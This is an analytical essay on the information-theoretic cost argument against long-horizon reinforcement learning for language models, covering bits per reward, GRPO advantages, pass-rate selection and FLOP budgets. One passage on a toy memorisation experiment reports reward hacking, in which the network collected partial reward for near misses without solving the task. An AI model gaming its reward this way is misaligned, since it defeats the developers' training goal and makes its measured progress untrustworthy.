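# Information per training episode as a cost argument against long-horizon reinforcement learning

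## The argument and the terms it uses

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Companies train these models in two main stages. During pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token of existing text. During reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, such as maths problems or programming jobs, and the training makes it more likely to repeat what it did in successful attempts. Since 2024, the leading companies have relied more and more on reinforcement learning and applied it to increasingly long tasks.

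Several researchers have argued that reinforcement learning on long tasks should be expensive. Next-token prediction gives a model something to learn from at every token, but reinforcement learning, in its simplest form, gives it only a pass or a fail at the end of an attempt that may be a million tokens long. That result carries no more information after a day's work than after a minute's. On this reasoning, the model learns less per unit of compute as tasks get longer, and training on tasks of many hours or weeks may cost more than anyone can pay.

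### How the two kinds of training work

In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel imagines a model training on the sentence "The sky is blue". The model reads "The sky is" and spreads its probability over the 100,000 or so tokens in its vocabulary, giving "blue" perhaps 0.001%. Because "blue" comes next in the text, the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make "blue" more probable after those words, then moves on to the next token. Patel then asks what would happen if the same word were taught by reinforcement learning. The model would produce a token, be told it was wrong, and try another, which could take about 100,000 tries.

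In practice, reinforcement learning starts from a base model, which has been pre-trained and can already do some of the tasks some of the time. Andrej Karpathy, formerly a researcher at OpenAI and Tesla, described the normal procedure to Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. The model attempts one maths problem, say, a hundred times in parallel. Each attempt, from the prompt to the final reward, is an episode. A program checks the answers against the correct one and finds that three are right. Each attempt gets a single score at the end, based only on its result, which is called an outcome reward. The share of attempts that succeed, here 3%, is the pass rate.

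The algorithm that turns those scores into changes to the model is a policy gradient. For each episode it computes

change in parameters ∝ A × Σₜ ∇ log π(tokenₜ | all earlier tokens)

where π is the probability the model gave to the token it produced, and ∇ log π is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that token more likely. The multiplier A sets how far to move, and its sign sets whether to move towards the token or away from it. Averaged over many episodes, these changes push up the expected reward, which is the objective that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* writes down for the method. In the oldest version, which lecture slides from the University of Washington present under the name REINFORCE, A is just the reward. With rewards of 1 and 0, the three correct attempts then get a push and the other 97 do nothing.

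Modern versions replace the raw reward with an advantage, which is how much better the episode did than expected. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which researchers at DeepSeek published in 2024, estimates the expected reward from the attempts themselves. In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and colleagues use a similar scheme. They sample several attempts at one problem and subtract the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. In Karpathy's example the average is 0.03, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of +0.97 and each wrong one gets −0.03. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes the sizes of the advantages but not their signs. If all hundred attempts fail, or all hundred pass, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update.

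Because A sits outside the sum, every token in an episode gets the same multiplier, including tokens the model spent on a wrong approach before it recovered. This is Karpathy's main complaint. Credit assignment means working out which of an episode's many choices caused its result. The plain algorithm does not attempt this within an episode, and relies on averaging over many episodes to cancel the errors.

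A bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. A FLOP is one floating-point arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication. Researchers measure the computation used in training in total FLOP.

### What makes a task long

People use "long-horizon" in at least four senses when discussing training. A task can be long in tokens, meaning that the model generates a lot of text. It can be long in steps, meaning that the model takes many separate actions, such as running a command or opening a file. It can take a lot of clock time. It can also be work that would take a skilled person a long time, however long the model takes.

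These can easily differ. An agent that launches a simulation and waits overnight for the output has used many hours, but only two steps and perhaps a few hundred tokens. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* gives an opposite example, in which Claude, Anthropic's model, plays Pokémon and wanders for hours through levels that a person would finish in minutes.

Most of the published evidence on long tasks uses the human measure. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long a task, in human working time, a given model can complete with a given reliability, and posts new measurements in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The measure is less clear for very long tasks. METR (2026) points out that all the tasks in one of its sets are self-contained, whereas most months-long human work requires collaboration. Because none of its tasks involve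 going back and forth with a human, METR says there is no right answer to whether a model with a three-year horizon would replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager or with none.

The cost argument is about tokens, since the model does arithmetic for each token it generates. Clock time matters because it determines how long a training run takes, and steps matter mostly for credit assignment. Going from "models can now do tasks that take people a day" to "training episodes must now be enormous" assumes some conversion rate between human hours and tokens, and that rate may change as models change.

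### The argument as premises and a conclusion

1. An outcome reward carries at most about one bit of information, however long the episode before it.
2. Longer tasks need longer episodes.
3. The compute that an episode costs grows with its length.
4. The bits a model receives limit what it can learn.

Therefore, as tasks lengthen, a model learns less per unit of compute.

The first three premises imply that a model receives at most one bit of information per episode, while the number of FLOP per episode grows. Only premise 4 turns this into a claim about learning, and it needs the most scrutiny. If a skill takes few bits to teach, a model could receive very little information per FLOP and still learn the skill with a tolerable amount of compute. Some bits may also be more useful than others. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, a reply from July 2026, relies on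 this point: a reward concerns only success at the task, while most of what next-token prediction teaches has little to do with any particular task.

Counting the bits in a pass-or-fail reward tests premise 1 in the simplest case. A further test is whether the premise still holds when developers supply more information per episode through partial credit, scores for individual steps, written feedback or token-level scores. Premise 2 depends on whether developers can teach a long task using shorter episodes. Dividing the bits by the compute tests premise 3 and gives the argument its main number. Testing premise 4 requires estimating how many bits a new skill needs and how the training signal weakens as tasks get longer, then checking the estimate against measured training.

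### Where the argument comes from

The intuition is older than today's language models. In 2016 Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, compared intelligence to a cake. Learning by prediction from raw data was the cake, learning from labelled examples was the icing, and reinforcement learning was the cherry, because a reward supplies only a few bits of information once in a while.

A quantitative version arrived in 2020, in a forecast of when AI might transform the economy. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated the compute needed to train a "transformative" model, one with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution. For a model built like existing neural networks she used the formula

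training FLOP = F × H × KP^α

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second (a second of its own experience). KP^α is the number of data points it needs, which rises with its parameter count P. H is the "effective horizon length", in subjective seconds per data point. In a passage that the AI Futures Project quotes, she defined it as the amount of data a model must process before one can tell, with a given confidence, whether a small change to the model made it better or worse.

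In an interview with Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra put it more simply: what counts as a data point? It could be one word, predicted well or badly. It could be a ten-minute game of StarCraft that ends in a win or a loss, or an hour on a hard maths problem before turning to the answer. At the extreme it could be an animal's life, which ends with offspring or without. Cost is proportional to H, so the choice matters enormously. Her median estimates ran from about 10³¹ FLOP to about 10³⁸ depending on the horizon, and she called H her biggest source of uncertainty, with everything from one second to several years plausible. (A year has about 30 million seconds, which accounts for nearly all of that range.)

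Effective horizon length differs from task length, though people often confuse the two. Cotra gives the example of a model that answers customer service calls. A call lasts a few minutes, but her best guess for the effective horizon was substantially shorter, because much of what the model has to learn is idiomatic English, which it can learn from one token to the next, and because the right reply to a customer seldom depends on how the call will end. She also distinguished unreliable rewards from delayed ones, which researchers tend to lump together as noise. Researchers can handle unreliable rewards by averaging over more parallel attempts, but when a reliable reward arrives only after a long sequence of actions (walk to the kitchen, put the coffee on, wait, pour), they need intermediate rewards to shorten the feedback loop.

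*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* describes the horizon as the length of a task's feedback loop, and says it is up to eight orders of magnitude longer for running a company than for balancing a pole on one's hand. It also says that transfer from other tasks, or a curriculum of gradually harder ones, can reduce the amount of task-specific data needed. This is a serious qualification for today's systems, because a language model entering reinforcement learning has already had most of its training. Cotra's formula multiplies the horizon H by the number of data points, which depends on the size of the whole model, so such a model might need far fewer long episodes than the formula implies.

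The argument reappeared in autumn 2025, applied to language models and stated in bits. Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines used it to explain why a very small set of extra parameters can hold everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. The philosopher Toby Ord stated it most fully as a claim about the future of AI in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), which estimates the loss of information per hour of training at a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. Ord also quotes the software entrepreneur Steve Newman on month-long projects: "One bit of learning per month is a slow way to make ..."

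Karpathy gave the argument its popular phrase when he told Patel that reinforcement learning amounts to "sucking supervision through a straw." A minute or more of work produces one number at the end, and training spreads that number over the whole attempt. Karpathy objects partly to how little information this provides, as Ord does, and partly to rewarding wrong turns along with the solution. Patel's essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast then added the pass rate to the calculation, because a predictable pass or fail result carries much less than one bit of information.

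### Costly, narrow or infeasible

Writers draw conclusions of quite different strength from this argument. The weak conclusion is that reinforcement learning on long tasks gives a developer less information per FLOP than shorter tasks or next-token prediction, and that the developer has to compensate for this somehow. This follows more or less directly if the four premises hold.

Ord argues for a middle position, that the learning will be narrow. He thinks reinforcement learning can take a model very far in the areas developers train it on, but that improvements will spill over into other areas less than they did when companies scaled up pre-training. He offers this as a hypothesis, his best guess at how such an inefficient method could have worked so well. His evidence comes largely from game-playing systems. DeepMind's Atari agents usually got worse at learning one game after training on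 another, and a superhuman Go program could not play noughts and crosses. Those agents had no pre-training on text, so they are weak evidence about a language model that starts out with broad knowledge. Ord's conclusion also needs a premise that is not among the four, that breadth takes many more bits than depth.

The strong conclusion is that training on very long tasks is infeasible. This matters because the optimistic case for current methods, according to Nathan Lambert in Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, depends entirely on reinforcement learning being able to learn ever harder tasks. A low yield per FLOP is not enough to establish infeasibility. One would have to show that the number of bits required, multiplied by the price of each, exceeds any realistic budget, and that no cheaper source of the same bits exists. Newman's remark leans toward the strong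 conclusion but does not reach it. Karpathy does not hold it either. The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning"* reports that he expects this kind of training to keep growing substantially, though he thinks real breakthroughs will need other ways of learning.

### A hypothetical training run

Whether the amount of compute is tolerable depends on the actual quantities. As a hypothetical example, a model with 100 billion active parameters (those used to compute each token, which in some designs are only a fraction of the total) trains on 10,000 tasks and makes 16 attempts at each. In every attempt it generates one million tokens, and then a program marks the result as a pass or a fail. That makes 160,000 episodes and 160 billion generated tokens.

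The model is hypothetical, and the numbers are round but plausible. DeepSeek sampled each question 16 times when it trained its reasoning model R1-Zero, according to Thinking Machines. In the Oxford AIGI essay, Ord guesses that OpenAI's o3 needed a million output tokens for tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. Suppose that four of the 16 attempts at a task succeed. The group's average reward is 0.25, so each success gets an advantage of +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. The algorithm applies each attempt's advantage to all million of its tokens, about as much text as eight novels.

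## Counting the bits in a reward

The less expected a result is, the more information it carries. If a model passes a task with probability p, a pass carries −log₂ p bits and a failure carries −log₂(1 − p) bits. At a pass rate of 50%, both are worth exactly 1 bit. At 1%, a pass is worth 6.6 bits, but 99 attempts in 100 fail, and each failure is worth only 0.014. Weighting the two results by how often they occur gives the average per episode:

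H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This quantity, the entropy of the result, is the most information a pass-or-fail reward can carry on average. Its formula does not include the episode's length. The table gives the entropy at several pass rates. It also gives the chance that 16 attempts at a task all get the same result, in which case GRPO learns nothing from them.

| Pass rate | Bits from a pass | Bits from a failure | Average bits per episode | Chance that 16 attempts all agree |
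| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.003% |
| 25% | 2 | 0.42 | 0.81 | 1% |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 19% |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.014 | 0.081 | 85% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.0014 | 0.011 | 98% |

The average is symmetrical, so a task that the model passes 99% of the time also yields 0.081 bits. In the hypothetical run, the pass rate is 25%, so the 160,000 episodes carry at most about 130,000 bits in total, or 16 kilobytes from 160 billion generated tokens. At a pass rate of 1%, the total would be under 2 kilobytes. Thinking Machines estimates 320,000 bits for one of its maths training runs (10,000 problems with 32 attempts each). This figure is an upper limit because it assumes a full bit per attempt.

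Showing the model the right answer gives it −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it had assigned to that answer. A passing attempt gives the same number of bits, but a shown answer gives them every time. If p is 1%, the model gets 6.6 bits from each answer it sees and 0.081 bits on average from each attempt it makes, a factor of about 80. This comparison assumes that somebody already has the answer. If the developer has to find it by sampling the model until an attempt passes, that takes 100 attempts on average, and the 6.6 bits work out to 0.066 per attempt.

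Training a model to imitate its own successful attempts provides a training signal at every token, but the model wrote those tokens itself, so the only new information is which attempts passed. A policy gradient has that information too, so a correct count of bits gives imitation no advantage. In practice, imitation works less well than a policy gradient. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* treats this as evidence that counting bits per token gives the wrong prediction, but that prediction depends on counting the model's own tokens as new information.

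### Patel's narrow band

Patel writes information per FLOP as samples per FLOP multiplied by bits per sample, and he thinks earlier discussion had neglected the bits per sample. For a one-token answer, he plots two curves against the pass rate p: H(p) for reinforcement learning and −log₂ p for labels. On a linear axis from 0 to 100%, reinforcement learning seems to compare reasonably well, since its curve is lower than the label curve at pass rates below 50% but higher at pass rates above 50%.

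Patel argues that this picture is misleading because it doesn't reflect how much compute each improvement takes. If performance follows a power law, going from a pass rate of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 takes about as much compute as going from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The pass rates therefore belong on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances mean equal compute. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has to improve its pass rate by five factors of ten, and a pass-or-fail reward carries more than a tenth of a bit only over roughly the last two.

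His readers found several problems with this. Reinforcement learning appears to beat labels at pass rates above 50% only because Patel compares an average over both results with the information from one particular label. One reader worked out an example with three possible next tokens, at probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A label then gives 1.49 bits on average, and a right-or-wrong verdict on a sampled guess gives 0.91. Labels can never give less information on average, because anyone who knows the answer can work out the verdict.

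Other readers doubted the logarithmic scale. They said the error rate roughly follows a power law, and only once the pass rate is high, so going from 90% to 99% may take as much training as reaching 90% did. If so, much more of the training happens at high pass rates than Patel's chart implies. The objection seems right, but it matters less for a language model that starts reinforcement learning with a pass rate of 10% or 25%, because pre-training has already covered most of the range where the two curves differ enormously.

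Patel corrected his account of variance. He had written that low pass rates were even worse than the formula implied, because the model must sample a correct answer to learn anything important, and an untrained model would need about 300,000 samples for a 95% chance of getting one. A reader pointed out that H(p) already averages over the rare, informative passes and the common, uninformative failures, so Patel was counting the same problem twice. He rewrote the passage to say that updates at low pass rates are erratic, because the model learns almost nothing from batches without a pass, and then a batch with one produces a spike.

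Patel had described the variance of the updates as exploding late in pre-training. Another reader said that the variance stays about the same, but the signal-to-noise ratio (the size of the average update compared with its random variation) falls. According to this reader, the learnable part shrinks, leaving mostly text that nobody could predict, such as a stranger's favourite colour.

### An experiment with memorised numbers

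An individual's blog post, *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, tests the gap on a toy problem in which a small neural network has to memorise one random number between 1 and N. The network is either shown the number as a label or has to guess it and is told only whether the guess was exactly right. There were 60 training runs, with ten random seeds per condition. Training with labels took 2 episodes whatever the value of N. Training with right-or-wrong feedback took 19 episodes for N = 10, 129 for N = 100 and 599 for N = 500, and the fitted growth is proportional to N^0.89.

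The results fit H(p) better than one bit per episode, which the author takes them to confirm. Identifying one number in 100 takes log₂ 100 = 6.6 bits, so seven episodes would be enough at one bit each. A guess with a 1% chance of being right carries 0.081 bits, which implies roughly 80 episodes, much nearer the measured 129. The network also needed more tries in each case than blind guessing, which would hit the number after 10, 100 and 500 tries on average. The author nevertheless calls the network slightly better than random search, based on the exponent.

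The study is too small to be strong evidence, since it covers only one task and one simple kind of network. Its counts are also inconsistent, because 60 runs at ten per condition would make six conditions, but the results list nine. The author tried the same thing with language models, but only 3 of 120 runs converged, and the author blames badly chosen settings.

### What the ceiling leaves out

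H(p) limits the information the reward adds once the episode is known, but not the information in the episode itself. During a million-token programming job, a model may open dozens of files, run tests and read error messages, and one message that names the failing line can hold far more than a bit about what went wrong. *STRIDE* (2026) describes the reward as a many-to-one mapping in which attempts with completely different errors get the same number, which gives the model no indication of where or why it failed.

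An ordinary policy gradient uses files and error messages only as context. Its sum runs over the tokens that the model produced, so the update can change what the model does after reading an error message, but it does not train the model to predict the message. If an attempt ends with an advantage of zero, it produces no update, however much the model read. Methods that learn directly from tool output can avoid this limit.

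A one-bit reward adds at most one bit of information about the task, even though the update changes billions of parameters. The model and its own attempt determine the direction of the change. The reward enters only through A, which multiplies the whole update by a single number.

One bit of feedback can also settle more than one bit of uncertainty. *Leveraged Learning* (Chernowitz, 2026) shows this with a function that takes 0 or 1 and returns 0 or 1. There are four such functions, so a learner with no prior knowledge has to ask about both inputs to identify the right one. If the learner already knows that the function is not constant, a one-bit answer about one input settles both outputs, because if 0 gives 1, then 1 must give 0. A pre-trained model may be in a similar position, since it already knows a lot about which ways of working tend to go together. The learner in the example starts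 with correct beliefs and updates them perfectly, however, so the example shows that this effect is possible but not how much of it occurs in language models. Still, premise 4 cannot follow from premise 1 by arithmetic alone.

### Scores finer than pass or fail

A score from 0 to 100 has 101 possible values, so it can carry at most log₂ 101 ≈ 6.7 bits. It reaches that maximum only if every value is equally likely and every difference in score reflects a difference in the work. If a judge gives the same piece of work 71 on one occasion and 74 on another, some of the bits reflect the judge's inconsistency rather than the quality of the work.

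Standard algorithms can make this worse. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) models each score as true quality plus noise. When the attempts in a group are about equally good, dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, turns tiny accidental differences into full-sized advantages. Removing that division improved results with a learned judge and made no difference on maths problems with exact pass-or-fail rewards. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) found a similar effect in a recommendation system that scored an item by how many of 40 people had named it. A group's only hit could get the same advantage whether one person had named the item or all 40 had. One training run diverged under this scheme, though another trained normally once the developers controlled output length.

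With finer scores, training can also reinforce failed attempts. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *CoRPO* that a failed attempt can still beat its group's average. Suppose four attempts all fail and score −2, −2, −2 and −1. The average, which serves as the baseline, is −1.75, so the last attempt gets an advantage of +0.75 and the algorithm reinforces a wrong solution. They prevent this by keeping the baseline at or above the lowest score that counts as correct.

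The memorisation experiment included a reward for guessing closer to the number, which should have been far more informative than a right-or-wrong reward. With it, the network needed 7,004 episodes at N = 10 and failed to converge within 10,000 at the larger values of N. The author attributes this to reward hacking, meaning that the network learned to collect the partial reward for near misses, but offers little evidence beyond the failure itself. Even a perfectly reliable score is still one number multiplying every token in the episode, unless the developer scores separate stages.

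### Choosing tasks by pass rate

The table is a reason to give the model tasks that it passes about half the time. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reaches the same conclusion from the variance of the reward, p(1 − p), which also peaks at 50%, and keeps only tasks in a middle band. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) calculates that GRPO removes wrong answers at a speed proportional to [p(1 − p)]^(3/2), which falls off faster than the entropy does. At a pass rate of 1%, the reward carries 8% of its maximum information, but by this formula training moves at less than 1% of its maximum speed. GRPO therefore probably extracts less from very hard tasks than the entropy ceiling allows.

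Experiments support avoiding the extremes of difficulty, but agree less on which difficulty is best. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), a maths model with 7 billion parameters averaged 47.6 after training on medium-difficulty tasks and 46.7 after training on the full set. Training only on the hardest group, tasks the model never solved, lowered its score by 11.2 points. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) found that moving on to somewhat harder tasks worked better than staying at medium difficulty throughout, but that even harder tasks hurt performance. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) goes further and attributes most of the gain to the hardest examples when the developer can afford to label only a limited number.

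These results are easier to reconcile if pass rates change during training. H(p) describes one attempt by the current model. A task that starts at a 10% pass rate goes through 50% as the model improves and may supply useful information for a long time, while a task that starts at 50% soon becomes too easy. The best task for the next update may therefore not be the most useful one over the whole run.

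Developers also have to know the pass rate, and measuring it takes attempts. *Cross-Epoch Adaptive Rollout Optimization for RL Post-Training* (2026) describes a method that keeps a running estimate of each task's pass rate from earlier rounds and gives more attempts to tasks near 50%. None of this helps if the model never passes a task. *How Can LLM RL Work* accepts Patel's point here and describes "mid-training" as the usual solution. In mid-training, the model does more next-token prediction on text resembling the target tasks until it succeeds often enough for reinforcement learning to start.

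### Tasks on which every attempt agrees

If a model attempts a task K times and passes each attempt with probability p, the chance that all the attempts pass or all fail is p^K + (1 − p)^K. In the hypothetical run, this happens to one task in a hundred at a 25% pass rate and to 85% of tasks at a 1% pass rate. At the lower rate, about 136 billion of the 160 billion generated tokens contribute nothing to the update. A developer can drop these tasks to avoid diluting the batch, but only after the model has generated the tokens.

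Average pass rates understate the problem. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on school maths problems, with a group of four attempts at each. The model's average pass rate was about 25%. If every problem had been equally hard, all four attempts would have received the same reward in 32% of groups, but in the run they logged, this happened in 69%. On most problems, the model either almost always failed or almost always succeeded.

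They also showed that a model can learn from a group of attempts that all fail. Instead of subtracting the group's average reward, which discards this information, they gave every pass an advantage of +1 and every failure −1. Training then makes the failed attempts less likely, which makes everything else, including success, more likely. With four attempts per problem, accuracy rose from 25.5% before training to 73.8%, compared with 28.4% when subtracting the average. With eight attempts, the two methods reached 85.8% and 81.7%. At a pass rate of 1%, though, 16 straight failures carry only 0.23 bits in total, so a model can learn little from unanimous failures on very hard tasks.

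### More attempts at the same task

The information gained from repeated attempts at one task can grow more slowly than the number of attempts. Suppose a problem has one right answer, which is initially equally likely to be any of V possibilities, and the grader never makes mistakes. The model makes K attempts without any outside hint and produces M different answers. At most one of those answers is right, so the grader can return only M + 1 patterns of results, one for each answer that might be right and one in which every attempt fails. The results therefore give at most log₂(M + 1) bits about the answer, and M cannot exceed K. For 16 attempts the limit is 4.1 bits, and doubling to 32 attempts adds less than one more. If V is 100,000 and the model guesses blindly, 16 different guesses yield 0.003 bits.

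This logarithmic limit depends heavily on the problem having one short answer. A long programming job has many acceptable solutions, and two attempts of a million tokens each will almost never end in identical code. Any combination of passes and failures is then possible, and the ceiling goes back to 16 bits for 16 attempts, or 13 at a pass rate of 25%. The calculation also counts only information about the answer to one problem, while a developer mostly wants the model to learn habits that carry over to other problems.

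The best number of attempts varies in practice. For a small search agent, *Search-E1* (2026) found that cutting the group from five attempts to three lowered the score by 0.9 points, while raising it to eight added 0.1 points and used 46% more compute. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) held the total number of samples per problem fixed and usually got the best results with groups of 32 or 64. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that small groups were better on a small compute budget and large groups on a large one. If each attempt at a long task takes a million tokens, a group of 64 uses 64 million tokens per task, and at a pass rate of 1% there is still a 53% chance that none of the attempts passes.

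## Dividing the bits by the compute

For a model with N active parameters, generating a token takes about 2N FLOP, because each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the compute behind AI models, uses the same rule, counting only active parameters. Training on the token takes about 6N more FLOP: 2N to process the token again, and about 4N to work backwards through the network and find how each parameter should change.

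A generated token therefore takes 8N FLOP in total. A token of pre-training text takes 6N, because the text already exists. In the hypothetical run, N is 100 billion, so an episode of one million tokens takes 8 × 10¹¹ × 10⁶ = 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

### Information per FLOP

Ord's comparison for Oxford AIGI starts with the information in one token of text. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 or 100,000 carries about 16 bits for a model that doesn't know which tokens are common, and about 11 bits for one that knows their frequencies. After reading trillions of tokens, a model can predict the next token fairly well from the preceding text, and Ord estimates that each token carries about 3 bits for most of pre-training.

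Ord checks that last figure against GPT-4, which he assumes has about 10¹² parameters (3 × 10¹³ bits of storage) and about 10¹³ tokens of training data. That comes to 3 bits of storage per token. The close match surprised him, and he guesses that inefficiency in learning from the text roughly cancels inefficiency in storing what was learned. The match is weak evidence because it compares the data with the model's capacity rather than with what the model retained. If each parameter held 3 useful bits instead of 30, GPT-4 would have retained only 0.3 bits per token.

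Ord allows one bit of information per episode of reinforcement learning. Reasoning problems with answers of more than 10,000 tokens then give under 1 bit per 10,000 tokens, and agent tasks that take a person about an hour and a half give under 1 bit per million tokens.

Ord makes clear that both episode lengths are guesses, since the leading companies rarely publish the lengths they train on. For reasoning problems, he relied on DeepSeek's R1, which used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a maths competition in its first version and 23,000 in a later one. His estimate of a million tokens for agent tasks starts from METR's tests, in which o3 could use up to about 16 million tokens per task, including everything it read. These figures come mostly from testing finished models, and training episodes may differ in length. The figure of 3 bits per token is also a rough judgement, and the figure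 for GPT-4's size is unofficial.

With those inputs, next-token prediction yields 3 bits for every 6N FLOP, and a reinforcement learning episode of L tokens yields at most 1 bit for 8NL FLOP. Next-token prediction therefore yields at least 4L times as many bits per FLOP.

| Tokens per episode | Most bits per generated token | Next-token advantage per token | Next-token advantage per FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
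| 10 thousand | 0.0001 | 30,000 | 40,000 |
| 1 million | 0.000001 | 3 million | 4 million |
| 100 million | 0.00000001 | 300 million | 400 million |

These lengths span the range Lambert gave in Interconnects in 2025. Developers were generating 10,000 to 100,000 tokens per answer in training, and the tasks people hoped to train on next would need 1 million to 100 million. The hypothetical run has a 25% pass rate, so each episode carries 0.81 bits, which raises the run's ratio from 4 million to 4.9 million.

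Ord's headline range of 1,000 to 1,000,000 is lower than the ratios in the table. At 3 bits per token, a factor of 1,000 corresponds to episodes of about 330 tokens, much shorter than either of his examples. But his conclusion would hold even if the 3-bit figure were far off. He calculates that a model would have to learn less than one bit per million tokens in pre-training, or about one bit per 100,000 parameters, before pre-training fell to the ceiling for million-token episodes. He also accepts that some of the information in ordinary text has little value, which the ratio doesn't account for.

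### The absolute cost

In absolute terms, all 160,000 episodes of the hypothetical run would take 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the run would use about 0.6% as much compute.

Epoch calls its GPT-4 estimate low-precision because it is based on the hardware and the length of the training run. That method multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the running time and the share of top speed achieved, which is often assumed. The FLOP formula gives nearly the same answer, however. According to unofficial reports, GPT-4 has about 280 billion active parameters and was trained on 13 trillion tokens, and 6 × 280 billion × 13 trillion is 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

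For the price of the hypothetical run, the developer could have pre-trained the same model on about 210 billion more tokens of text, which carry about 640 billion bits. The run's episodes carry at most 130,000 bits. The run is therefore extremely inefficient by Ord's measure, although a large AI company could still easily afford it.

Real runs can involve far more episodes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a run whose twelve main training jobs processed more than 80 million episodes, 500 times as many as the hypothetical run. Even at a full bit each, 80 million pass-or-fail results would fill only 10 megabytes. The next table applies both episode counts to the hypothetical model.

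| Tokens per episode | FLOP per episode | FLOP for 160,000 episodes | FLOP for 80 million episodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 thousand | 8 × 10¹⁵ | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 6.4 × 10²³ |
| 1 million | 8 × 10¹⁷ | 1.3 × 10²³ | 6.4 × 10²⁵ |
| 100 million | 8 × 10¹⁹ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 6.4 × 10²⁷ |

The largest estimate in Epoch's list from about mid-2025 is 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for xAI's Grok-3. Eighty million episodes of a million tokens each would take about a seventh of that compute. At 100 million tokens each, they would take about 14 times the Grok-3 estimate. Beam itself took far less compute to train, since it has 23 billion active parameters and half of its episodes finished within about 12 minutes. The number of episodes that a skill requires therefore matters as much as their length, and the ratio of bits to FLOP does not determine that number.

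### Costs outside the formula

The 2N and 6N rules leave out attention, in which a model compares each new token with every earlier token in its context (the text it has in view). Each comparison takes about 4 FLOP per layer for every unit of the layer's width. Suppose the hypothetical model has 80 layers, each 10,000 units wide, which makes roughly 100 billion parameters in a standard design. Each comparison then takes 3.2 million FLOP across all layers, and attention takes more compute per new token than the other 2N FLOP once the context passes about 62,000 tokens.

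If the million-token episode is one unbroken context, the model looks back over 500,000 tokens on average. Attention then takes eight times as much compute as everything in the formula, so the whole episode takes nine times the original estimate. The run's total rises to about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 5% to 6% of the GPT-4 estimate. Because attention compute grows with the square of the context length, a single context of 100 million tokens would be infeasible under this design.

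Developers can reduce this extra computation. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model in which one layer in four uses full attention and the rest use a version whose computation per token does not grow with the context. According to the report, the model handles a million tokens with about a quarter of the usual memory and computation. With full attention in a quarter of the layers, the hypothetical episode would take roughly three times the computation the formula estimates, instead of nine times. Developers can also limit the context and compress older material, as in the coding agent in *Li²SAO* (2026), which has a context of 128,000 tokens and runs for at most 300 turns. If the context repeatedly filled to that size and emptied again, the hypothetical episode would take only about twice the formula's estimate.

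Agents also read a lot, and the model has to process every file and error message at 2N FLOP per token while it works and up to 6N more in training. Each step begins with the whole history so far, so the system caches intermediate results to avoid processing it all again. An agent that takes 100 steps in a context growing to a million tokens submits about 50 million tokens of history, so even if the cache covers 94% of them, the model still processes 3 million. Beam had cache rates above 94%, and for much of the run it still processed more new input tokens than it generated.

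### Chips, environments and discarded attempts

Counting FLOP also understates the hardware that generation needs. To produce each token, a GPU (the kind of chip that does most AI computation) has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, and its arithmetic units sit idle for much of that time. Episodes generated together can share each fetch, but long contexts take up memory, which limits how many episodes can run at once.

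By the formula, training takes three times as many FLOP as generation, but at its largest, Beam's system had about 4.5 times as many GPUs for generation (8,576) as for training (1,920). Poor hardware use explains only part of this difference, because the generation GPUs also had to process tool output and produced attempts that never reached the trainer. In an experiment on software tasks with an 8-billion-parameter model, *PEARL* (2026) found that generating the episodes took 81.8% of the running time, even with four times as many GPUs as training had. Generation therefore used about 18 times as much GPU time as training.

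The split between training and sampling varies with the setup. *Selective Rollout* (2026), which used episodes of at most 30 steps in a simulated household, found that training took about 50 times as much GPU time per token as sampling. That is far from the formula's ratio of three to one, so an estimate of GPU hours based on FLOP can be badly wrong.

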